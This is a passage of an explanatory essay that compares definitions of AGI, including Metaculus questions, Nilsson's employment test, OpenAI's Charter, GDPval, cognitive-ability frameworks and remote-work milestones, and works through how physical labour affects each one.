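The question resolves as soon as one of three things happens: a system publicly demonstrates all four abilities; its developers make a confident, credible statement that an existing system meets the criteria; or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses decides by majority vote that one does. The recorded date, however, is when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may be earlier.

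Under the second route, a developer might not have to show the finished car, but to resolve the Metaculus question it would have to state that one existing system can meet all four conditions, including the assembly of the car. A general announcement of AGI would not be enough. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition or a test.

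### The older question without a robot

Seven months before Barnett's question opened, a Metaculus user posting as Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a system with no robotic abilities. It too has to be a single unified system, and it must do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a program that could fool judges through text alone.
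- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam. The system sees only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
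- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Anthony's tasks are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Barnett requires only that at least some humans can do each of his tasks, and few people could average 90% across the subjects in MMLU.

The "weak" question is more demanding in one respect, though, because its Atari condition is the only one in either question that limits how much practice a system may have while it learns a skill. A system could therefore build the Ferrari and meet Barnett's other conditions, yet fail Anthony's Atari condition because it needed too much practice to learn the game. The Turing tests and exams also differ, so the three-year gap between the two medians is not due to the robotic assembly condition alone.

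### Conditions that AI has met

By early 2026 the Atari game appeared to be the only unmet condition in the weaker question. In February the business professor Ethan Mollick counted the other three as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

Those are three different models, and the question requires one. This is probably a small obstacle, since later models are better all round. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to check because AI companies rarely disclose exactly what they trained on. The Turing test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus' administrators have noted that judges in past Loebner contests gave the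 chatbots Winograd schemas. Fooling an unsuspecting user in casual conversation would not be enough.

The Atari game may now be within reach too. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. AGI Society also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that AI can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, though *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps. The weaker question was still open in late October 2026, possibly because nobody had run the right test.

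The knowledge exam is the one of Barnett's four conditions that AI has most clearly met. A separate Metaculus question on MMLU, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* by isinlor (2020), resolved to 20 June 2025.

The programming condition is probably also within reach, but it has no recent score. In early 2025, Ånestrand found a GPT-4 score of 22% on APPS, estimated that OpenAI's later model o3 would exceed 50%, and noted that developers had not tested most of the best models on the benchmark. AI has become far better at programming since then. Errors in the benchmark could still keep a capable model below 90%, because a correct program fails if even one of its test cases is faulty.

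No AI system is accepted as having passed the two-hour Turing test. A commercial chatbot would give itself away by refusing a request in safety-policy language or by answering an obscure question too well, so a developer would probably have to train a special version to imitate a person. The date of the first accepted pass depends partly on whether any company wants to train one.

Of the conditions, car assembly is the one for which it is hardest to argue that only a test is missing. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in 2026 that most robotic handling and assembly tasks were still largely confined to the lab.

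### Too strict and too lax

Todd thinks Barnett's question is too strict, because robotics is lagging and an AI might do remote jobs or help with scientific research well before it could build the car. He also thinks it is too lax, because no condition requires the AI to pursue a long project or have a new scientific insight. An AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

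Others share the second concern. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that meets the question's conditions would not deserve the name AGI. The market's creator had in mind a rigid model that could not develop new capabilities. But very few people had traded, and the creator decides the outcome largely by personal judgement.

The two faults do not cancel out, because the question resolves only when a system has met the last of its conditions. If the last is assembling the car, adding a condition about long projects would delay the date only if AI took even longer to meet it. The lack of such a condition therefore matters most if robots improve quickly.

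Progress since Todd's review has made the strictness more important. He worried that an AI could pass without being capable of new insight, but in September 2026, OpenAI presented its model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem while Barnett's question was still open. The evidence on long projects is more mixed. AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, so the first system to build the car might still be unreliable at an employee's work.

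### Whether forecasters read the fine print

Defenders of the question reply that regular Metaculus users know to forecast the written criteria, whatever the title suggests. Some forecasters do read such details. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

The forecasts give some support to this defence. Several academics had already argued in *Nature* that current AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards (described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and OpenAI's president had said much the same by September 2026. Yet in late October, the Metaculus median for Barnett's question was still 2030. Forecasters who followed only the public debate would probably have chosen an earlier date. But the same median could come from people who ignored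 the criteria and thought Astra fell short of AGI for other reasons.

Todd objects to the event that the question describes, so his objection still applies even if every forecaster reads the criteria. Careful forecasters would give a good estimate of when one system will meet four particular conditions, including building a model car. If a newspaper reports their median as the date of AGI without mentioning the car, readers may assume that AI will take until then to do their office jobs.

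## The employment test and economically valuable work

Nils Nilsson proposed in a 2005 article in *AI Magazine* that researchers test machines on paid jobs. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs humans ordinarily do. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

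### The jobs on Nilsson's list

Nilsson illustrated the test with 22 of the more than 1,500 job titles in America's Job Bank. He showed the same 22 in a Stanford lecture three years later, under the question "Can they be automated?" (Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*). Eight are plainly manual: housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler and hand packer. Ten consist mostly of desk work or conversation, such as programmer, paralegal and family counsellor. The other four (library assistant, security guard, tour guide and retail salesperson) mostly involve dealing with people or information, but also include physical tasks such as shelving books, patrolling buildings, leading groups around or restocking shelves.

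An AI without a body could therefore do ten of the 22 jobs, or 45%. If someone else did the physical parts of the four mixed jobs, the AI could do 14, or 64%.

Whether 64% would be enough depends on which of Nilsson's statements one follows. The article's abstract, which Adams and colleagues adopted as a practical goal for AGI research, refers to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". But Nilsson also anticipated colleagues' objection that nobody would ever automate all the jobs on his list. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things. By that standard, a system that could do only the desk jobs would not qualify.

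Foresight Institute points out that the coffee test covers only part of one job on this list, housekeeping cleaner. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, considers the employment test even more demanding than the "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as people do and earns a degree.

A job counts towards Nilsson's fraction when a machine can do it, even if a person still holds it. People could keep jobs that machines can do because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can usually gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a robot cleans twice as well as a person and keeps accounts a hundred times as well. As long as such robots are scarce, their owners will earn more by having them keep accounts, and people may go on cleaning. Counting only the jobs robots had taken would then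 understate what they could do.

### One teachable system for many jobs

Nilsson argued that engineers should try to pass the test with general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than with a separate machine for each job. These systems would start with minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

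Nilsson's employment test measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and tractors and combine harvesters now outdo people at much of that work. Measured against the jobs of 1800, this was enormous progress, but a combine harvester can't learn to pack boxes. The fraction alone doesn't distinguish many special-purpose machines from one machine that can learn many jobs, so the test measures general intelligence only if the same system does the work.

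In the lecture, Nilsson quoted Alan Turing on the advantage of a universal computer, which is that engineers can program one machine to do every task instead of building a new machine for each. Nilsson also listed attempts to "educate" simple, child-like programs, an idea that goes back to Turing. This approach only partly carries over to manual jobs. A roofer's helper needs strength and balance on a slope, while a home health aide needs a gentle grip, so one program might learn both jobs but need a different body for each.

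Teachability also affects how quickly a forecaster should expect the fraction of jobs that machines can do to grow. If each job required its own engineering project, the fraction would rise slowly over decades. A system that learned jobs as quickly as a new employee could raise it from low to high within a few years, at least for jobs that suited the available hardware. The dates for "some jobs" and "most jobs" would then be close together, though manual jobs might come later.

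### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because a machine has to outperform people, not just do the job acceptably, but it is also more lenient because "most" allows the system to fail at a large minority of work. "Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a robot that a person steers remotely.

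OpenAI does not state in the Charter whether manual work counts or how to measure "most". Taken literally, the definition includes manual work, because people pay for cleaning, building and nursing. But a reader who thinks of OpenAI as a software company may assume that the definition covers only computer work.

OpenAI's other descriptions of AGI don't settle whether it must be able to do physical work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. A system could be generally smarter than people but unable to load a dishwasher, so it might meet this description but not the Charter's. OpenAI's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, restates the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift in emphasis from AGI towards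 questions of power and the present.

The nearest thing to an answer is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for testing models on economically valuable tasks. OpenAI chose mainly digital occupations for it, but has not presented that choice of what to test as an interpretation of the Charter.

### The agreement with Microsoft

The lack of a precise definition mattered more when OpenAI's largest commercial agreement depended on AGI. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and its cloud service Azure remained the only host of OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, until the same point. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including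 models developed after AGI, which already limited how much depended on the definition.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had earlier agreed on a very different measure, under which AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This threshold has no physical requirement. Chatbots alone could meet it, and a robot that cleaned hotel rooms perfectly but lost money would not contribute to it.

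In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20%. Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) reported that Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

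The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the "until AGI" clause is gone. The change removes the main practical reason to settle what the Charter means. An expert panel applying the Charter's definition might have had to decide whether a system that could not clean a room outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. The payments and the licence now run to fixed dates, so they no longer depend on that decision.

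### How much work is "most"?

If "most" means more than half, the next question is how much work an AI could do without a body. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), which Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman wrote at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, gives a widely used estimate. They used O*NET, a US government-sponsored database that describes what workers in each occupation do, and ruled out an occupation if, for example, it required daily work outdoors or if operating vehicles or machinery was very important to it. By their estimate, people could do 37% of US jobs entirely at home, and these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. The average job in this group therefore paid about 45% more than the average job outside it.

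Both figures are below half. Suppose an AI outperforms people in every job they could do at home, but in no other. The table shows how it would fare under three readings of "most economically valuable work".

| What the reader counts | Share the AI can do | What it needs to exceed half |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 37% | About one in five of the remaining jobs |
| All wages | 46% | Jobs earning about 7% of the remaining wages |
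| Only jobs that people can do at home | 100% | It would have passed at 18.5% of all jobs |

The threshold depends heavily on which jobs count. Under the broadest reading of the Charter, an AI has to take on half of all jobs, but if only work that people can do at home counts, it has to take on fewer than a fifth of them. The same system could therefore have been AGI for years under one reading and still fall short under another. A remote-work definition avoids this ambiguity by counting only computer-based jobs, and surveys about the full automation of labour avoid it by counting every job.

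A job that people can't do at home is not necessarily manual, as the earlier example of pharmacists suggests. Employment figures give a rough idea of how many jobs are neither manual nor possible to do at home. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 2023 data in which eight mostly manual groups of occupations employed 59 million of 149.8 million US workers, or 40%: food preparation and serving, transport, production, health-care support, construction, repair, cleaning and farming. These groups contain hardly any of the jobs that Dingel and Neiman think people can do at home.

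That leaves roughly 23% of jobs in neither category, including those of many shop assistants, nurses and police officers. A bodiless AI that could do all the home-based jobs would need a little over half of these to reach 50% of all jobs. Whether it reached that share would depend largely on whether employers could separate the physical parts of these jobs from the rest. Dingel and Neiman's figure is also debatable, because they count most jobs in education as possible at home, which is more plausible for university lecturers than for teachers of six-year-olds.

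Measuring by wages raises a further problem, because AI could change the wages. Take the 46% of wages that go to home-based jobs, and suppose that competition from AI halves the pay in those jobs while everything else stays the same. Their share of total wages falls from 46% to 30%:

23 / (23 + 54) ≈ 0.30

When an AI automates a task, wages for that task can fall. The AI could then outperform people at a smaller share of economically valuable work, even though it has lost no ability. An economic definition therefore needs to value work at the wages of a base year, such as 2025. A measure based on wages also leaves out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare, although households pay for the same work when they hire someone to do it.

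### Counting job titles, workers and tasks

Nilsson's "fraction of these jobs" could mean a fraction of job titles or of the people who hold them. These can give very different results, as five of the titles on his list illustrate:

| Job on Nilsson's list | US workers in 2023 | AI applicability score |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | 5,490 | 0.369 |
| Geographer | 1,460 | 0.352 |
| Dishwasher | 463,940 | 0.018 |
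| Roofer's helper | 4,540 | 0.010 |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 836,230 | 0.008 |

The scores come from Tomlinson and colleagues, who analysed how people used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in 2024. A high score means people often used the chatbot, with some success, for the kinds of activity the job involves. A chatbot can't wash dishes, and AI has advanced greatly since 2024, so the scores are useful here only for the contrast between desk jobs and manual ones.

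An AI that could do only the first two jobs would cover 40% of the titles in this table but 0.5% of the workers. Counting titles gives one geographer as much weight as several hundred housekeeping cleaners. A forecaster studying AI's effect on the labour market should count workers or wages, but a researcher studying the breadth of an AI's abilities might reasonably count titles.

A different approach is to break each job into tasks. O*NET lists 18,796 of them, and Tomlinson and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 label every one as physical or not. A task counted as physical if it required touching or moving objects or people. Their instructions included an electrician repairing wiring from a ladder as an example of a physical task, and a chief executive planning company policy as an example of a non-physical one.

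To check GPT-5's labels, two people independently labelled a random sample of 200 tasks. GPT-5 agreed with one of them on 183 tasks and with the other on 184, while the two people agreed with each other on 181. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 and 0.84 between GPT-5 and the two people, and 0.80 between the two people. GPT-5 was therefore about as reliable as a third person would have been, and many of the disagreements probably concern tasks that are hard to classify.

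These figures also give a rough idea of how common physical tasks are. Kappa depends on how much agreement one would expect by chance, and that depends on how often the labellers answer "physical". For agreement on 183 of 200 tasks and a kappa of 0.82, the expected chance agreement is

(0.915 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.53

If two labellers each call a share *p* of the tasks physical, they agree by chance with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.53 when *p* is about 38% or about 62%. The same calculation gives about 50% for GPT-5 and the other person, and 39% or 61% for the two people. The physical share of the sample was therefore probably between 38% and 62%. This range rules out a large majority of physical or non-physical tasks, but it doesn't establish whether an AI without a body could do most of the tasks in O*NET.

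Even an exact share would not answer the question about "most" work, because a raw count gives every task equal weight. A task done by prosthodontists, dental specialists who numbered 570 in the 2023 data, would count as much as one done by 2.9 million customer service representatives. A task that takes up most of the day would also count the same as one that comes up once a year.

### Two physical tasks out of ten

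Suppose that every job in the economy consists of ten equally large tasks, two of which are physical. An AI without a body could do the other eight tasks in each job, but it couldn't do any job in full. It would score 0% in a count of jobs and 80% in a count of tasks.

An invented economy shows how the methods compare when jobs vary. It has 30 accountants, who earn $90,000 each and have no physical tasks; 30 building inspectors, who earn $70,000 each and have two physical tasks out of ten; and 40 cleaners, who earn $35,000 each and have nine out of ten. An AI outperforms people at all the non-physical tasks.

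| Method | Share of work that the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Workers whose whole job it can do | 30% |
| Wages of those workers | 44% |
| Tasks, weighted by number of workers | 58% |
| Tasks, weighted by wages | 73% |

The AI does most of the economically valuable work if one counts tasks, but not if one counts whole jobs. The building inspectors account for most of the difference. A definition that doesn't say whether "work" is counted in tasks or jobs allows either answer.

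Which method is better depends partly on how far employers can reorganize the work. If each inspector has to do the whole job, perhaps because inspections take place in distant towns, the AI can't replace any of them. If employers can divide the work, one person could do the physical tasks of five inspectors while the AI does the rest, so an employer with 30 inspectors would need only six. The task-based figure of 80% describes the second case. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that a list of tasks leaves out the "connecting glue" between them, which also has value, so splitting up a job may lose some of that value. They also mention cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still rose, because banks could open branches more cheaply and tellers spent more time on customers.

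The assumption that the ten tasks are equally large also matters. O*NET surveys workers about how important each task is, on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it is relevant to their job. Tomlinson and colleagues combine the answers into a weight:

weight = 2^importance × relevance

Each extra point of importance doubles the weight, so a task rated 5 counts four times as much as a task rated 3 with the same relevance. If the inspector's two physical tasks are rated 5 and the other eight are rated 3, all with equal relevance, each group has a combined weight of 64. The non-physical share of the job then falls from 80% to 50%, with the same list of tasks.

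The researchers doubled the weight with each point because they thought the five-point scale covers a very wide range of importance. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a task rated 5 contributes four times as much value as one rated 3. Anyone who uses O*NET to decide whether AI can do "most" work therefore has to judge how to weight the tasks, and that judgement could change the result.

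Data on how people use AI can't replace that judgement. Tomlinson and colleagues tried counting a kind of work as something AI could help with if it made up at least a set share of conversations with Copilot. Lowering that share from 1% to 0.01% changed the proportion of workers with half of their work covered from almost none to almost all. They concluded that such data are useful for comparing occupations but not for stating what fraction of the workforce AI affects.

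### What GDPval measures

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on realistic professional work. The name refers to gross domestic product. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues built the benchmark from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Within each sector, they selected the predominantly digital occupations that earned the most in total wages. They counted an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks did not involve physical or manual work.

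This procedure selected 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and mechanical engineers. It excluded cleaners, cooks, construction workers and other mainly manual occupations, however much they earned in total. Registered nurses qualified, but their GDPval tasks involve work such as writing a care plan, not giving an injection. The AI receives a request, often with reference files, and returns a document, spreadsheet, presentation or other file. An experienced professional then compares the result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

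In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's on just under half of the tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported a figure of 71% for its model GPT-5.2. That figure covers a much smaller part of the economy than the Charter's definition does, so it doesn't show that AI was outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

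Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of roughly $10 trillion in total US wages. Even if the benchmark perfectly represented all the work in these occupations, 71% of the tasks would correspond to about 21% of US wages, and a perfect score would correspond to 30%. The true share is lower, because up to 40% of the tasks in a qualifying occupation can be physical. If every occupation were at that limit, and wages were spread evenly over tasks, the non-physical work would account for $1.8 trillion, or 18% of all wages.

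GDPval also leaves out much of the digital work in these occupations. The AI gets a well-specified request and makes one attempt, whereas an employee often has to find out what a client wants, or revise a report as new information comes in. And a result "as good as" the expert's would not satisfy a definition that requires AI to outperform people.

GDPval can still be a good benchmark for its purpose. If the Charter's definition is read as being about computer work, a high score is relevant but not sufficient evidence that a system meets it. Testing a definition that counts all paid work would require a similar benchmark for the occupations GDPval excludes, with robots working in kitchens, on building sites and at bedsides, and professionals in those trades judging the results.

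## Cognitive-only and remote-work definitions

Cognitive-only definitions of AGI count mental abilities, and remote-work definitions count computer-based jobs. Both are meant to exclude manual work. OpenAI limited GDPval mostly to digital tasks but never limited its definition of AGI in the same way.

An AI can meet a remote-work definition of AGI without meeting a cognitive-only one, or the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can keep a musical beat, so an AI with no sense of rhythm could not reach their full score, though it could do almost every remote job. Another AI could match a well-educated adult on every test but lack a tax lawyer's training. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and say their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* likewise describes a dashboard that tracks AGI, the automation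 of remote labour and full self-driving as separate milestones.

### Ten components and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, counts about 16 broad abilities in the theory. Fuller versions of the theory include touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination, so Hendrycks and colleagues must have left these out deliberately.

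They kept a good deal that a robot would need. A system gets credit for knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, and for keeping track of its location in an environment. Five of the ten components cover much of the mental side of housework:

| Component | Abilities that a household robot would use | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a sequence of actions | 7 |
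| Visual processing | Recognizing objects, spatial reasoning | 4 |
| Working memory | Remembering where it is, following a long video | 4 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly, scanning a scene for an object | 3 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning a procedure and repeating it later | 0 |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4. It earned 18 of the 50 points in these five components and 39 of the 50 in the other five, which include general knowledge and mathematics. About three-quarters of its missing points were in abilities that would also help a robot. Progress towards this definition could therefore bring capable robots closer, even though its tests don't require a robot.

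Reynolds objects to giving every component the same weight. An AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage gets nine points for speed, although it cannot retain anything it learns. Reynolds suggests illustrative weights, from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. These weights raise GPT-5's score to about 64%, partly because memory storage, where it scored zero, counts for only 7%.

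The weights affect how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not when it qualifies, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every component. For the same reason, adding motor skills with a weight of just 1% would introduce a physical requirement, since a system that could not control a body would score at most 99%.

Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system only once, though a model might score 70% on reasoning problems one day and 30% on similar ones the next. Requiring a system to repeat its results in later sessions, without outside aids such as a searchable database, might delay the date it qualifies as AGI.

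### Google DeepMind's definitions

Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI by how well a system performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" AGI performs most of them at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. They do not list the tasks, but these presumably include ones that require vision and spatial reasoning, such as reading a floor plan, and exclude ones such as moving a robot arm.

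Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, builds on the earlier levels and sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. These include motor control, so although the framework is "cognitive", it does not exclude movement.

This ambiguity affects two well-known definitions that do not list specific abilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Neither definition requires control of a robot if "cognitive" is used as Hendrycks and colleagues use it, but both arguably do if it is used as in the 2026 framework, because nearly everyone can pick up a cup.

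Legg and Hassabis differ more clearly in the level of ability they require. An AI that reasoned like an ordinary adult could meet Legg's standard for Minimal AGI, but Hassabis' standard also includes what the most creative scientists can do. One would expect Hassabis to give a later date for this reason alone, so the gap between their forecasts does not measure the robotics lag.

### Remote workers

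*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches the majority of human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". The definition explicitly excludes interaction with the physical world and with other people. It also excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. In November 2026, Mollick judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI by this standard, with important weaknesses remaining within many tasks.

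A remote-work definition requires an AI to do whole jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an agent that joins a company like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and works independently on projects for weeks. An AI that needs a specially written prompt for each task would not qualify, even if its answers were excellent.

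The phrase does not specify how many kinds of job the worker must be able to do. One commenter on Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* asks whether an automated software engineer would be enough. Another quotes Aschenbrenner's broader prediction, which covers "all jobs that could be done remotely", and is unsure whether the two mean the same thing. The market's creator will accept Aschenbrenner's own verdict if he gives one. A system that a company used only internally could satisfy the market's criteria if the public knew about it.

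A third commenter argues that the AI should be able to handle objects, because almost all office workers have built something with their hands, and even programmers feel it when a phone responds badly to a swipe. This is a fair point about how people learn their jobs, but an AI that can design a good phone app without ever having touched a phone still meets a definition based on doing the job.

Another Manifold market asks in which year AI will reach human-level intelligence "mentally, not physically". Its creator discusses the four conditions in Barnett's Metaculus question and wants a stronger test overall, but explicitly drops the robot condition. In the copy of the page with these rules, the creator was still inviting clarifying questions and had told people not to trade yet. One suggestion in the discussion was to ask whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI to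 humans. Another version would count AGI as achieved when it generally made business sense to hire people only for their physical skills, or for reasons unrelated to performance, such as the law or public relations.

A definition based on what employers prefer depends partly on price and speed. If an AI does an accountant's job perfectly for $80 an hour and an equally good accountant costs $50, the employer will usually hire the accountant. Under the market's rules, an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, but a slower one can count if it is cheap enough. The suggested test also needs a threshold, since employers may prefer AI for the least skilled remote jobs long before they prefer it for most remote jobs.

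Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. It can use the same interfaces as a person working at a computer, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

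### Milestones from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also largely avoids the term AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of more precise milestones, including these:

| Milestone | Meaning | Working test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace the entire coding staff of a project developing AGI | As productive alone as the human coders would be without AI, using 5% of the project's computing power |
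| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate the same 95% at a far higher standard |

For the last two tests, the AI hypothetically starts in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. TED-AI doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, since there may be too few computers to run enough copies, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the relevant computing power in the United States.

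The standard for superintelligence is that the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice as large as the gap between the best human and the median professional. The project measures these gaps in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence has to be nine above it:

3 + 2 × 3 = 9

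None of these milestones has an explicit physical requirement. An Automated Coder could also be useless at every other remote job, so it could arrive well before AGI under a broader definition. If remote jobs are the 37% of US jobs that Dingel and Neiman estimated people could do at home, the 95% threshold covers only about 35% of all US jobs. A superintelligence by this definition could be unable to do nearly two-thirds of US jobs.

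### Operating a robot from a distance

A definition of AGI based on remote jobs contains a physical requirement if it counts anything a person can do entirely through a computer. For example, a person at home might restock shelves in a shop hundreds of kilometres away by watching a robot's cameras and steering its arms. An AI that took over this job would have to move bottles and boxes without dropping them.

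How much physical skill the AI needs depends on the robot. If the human operator only clicks on a bottle and the robot's software works out how to grip it, an AI with good vision and judgement could do the operator's job. But if the operator controls every finger movement, the AI has to supply the dexterity itself. The AI in the opening example, which could do every desk job but broke the glasses, could operate only the first kind of robot.

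As with the dishwasher robot, such a failure would point to a problem in the software, because the human operator uses the same cameras and arms. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills to avoid measuring the quality of a machine's hardware, but the hardware is the same in this comparison.

Under the AI Futures Project's threshold, the literal reading makes little difference as long as such jobs are rare, because TED-AI may fail at 5% of remote jobs. Suppose that it can do all 37% of US jobs that people can do at home, but can't operate any robots. Now let companies convert a further share *x* of all jobs, in percentage points, from on-site manual work to remote operation. The AI falls below the threshold once

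*x* / (37 + *x*) > 0.05

which happens when *x* exceeds about 1.9. With roughly 150 million US workers, that is almost three million people operating machines from a distance. Until then, the AI could meet the definition without moving a single box.

A threshold of 100% would leave no such allowance, so a single job of this kind would be enough to require physical skill. How much physical skill a definition requires also depends on whether its list of remote jobs is fixed. The AI Futures Project places its imagined AI in the present day, which ties the test to today's jobs. If a definition covers whatever jobs are remote when someone applies it, the list would grow as better robots let people do more manual jobs remotely. If people could do all manual work remotely, the definition would require as much physical skill as one that covered every job.

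The definitions differ in how much they settle:

| Definition | Treatment of robots operated from a distance |
|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | Leaves the question open |
| Manifold's "mentally, not physically" | Excludes robotics explicitly |
| Mollick's AGI | Excludes interaction with the physical world |
| TED-AI and superintelligence | Leave it open, but allow failure at 5% of remote jobs |
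| Powerful AI | Includes control of robots through a computer |

Amodei's definition is the only one in the table that explicitly includes robots, but it does not set a standard of dexterity. A chemist can start a laboratory robot from a laptop and leave it to measure out the liquids. An AI that does this is controlling a robot through a computer, even though equipment that somebody else designed makes all the precise movements. A forecaster who reads "can control robots" as "can do manual work" would be adding a much harder condition.

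The simplest way to keep physical skill out of a remote-work definition is to exclude jobs in which the worker controls a machine's movements from moment to moment. This would rule out driving a forklift by video link, but a dispatcher who tells warehouse robots which shelf to visit and a designer who sends a file to a 3D printer would still count as remote workers.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 whole remote projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The projects include animated advertisements, 3D models of jewellery, floor plans, data analysis and web games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

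The researchers excluded categories of work that required physical labour, such as local photography, and projects that depended on talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the results. They also excluded writing for websites and similar work because AI could already do many of those projects. The writing jobs would probably have raised the scores, while projects with clients and colleagues might have lowered them, so an AI's score is not an estimate of the share of remote jobs it can do.

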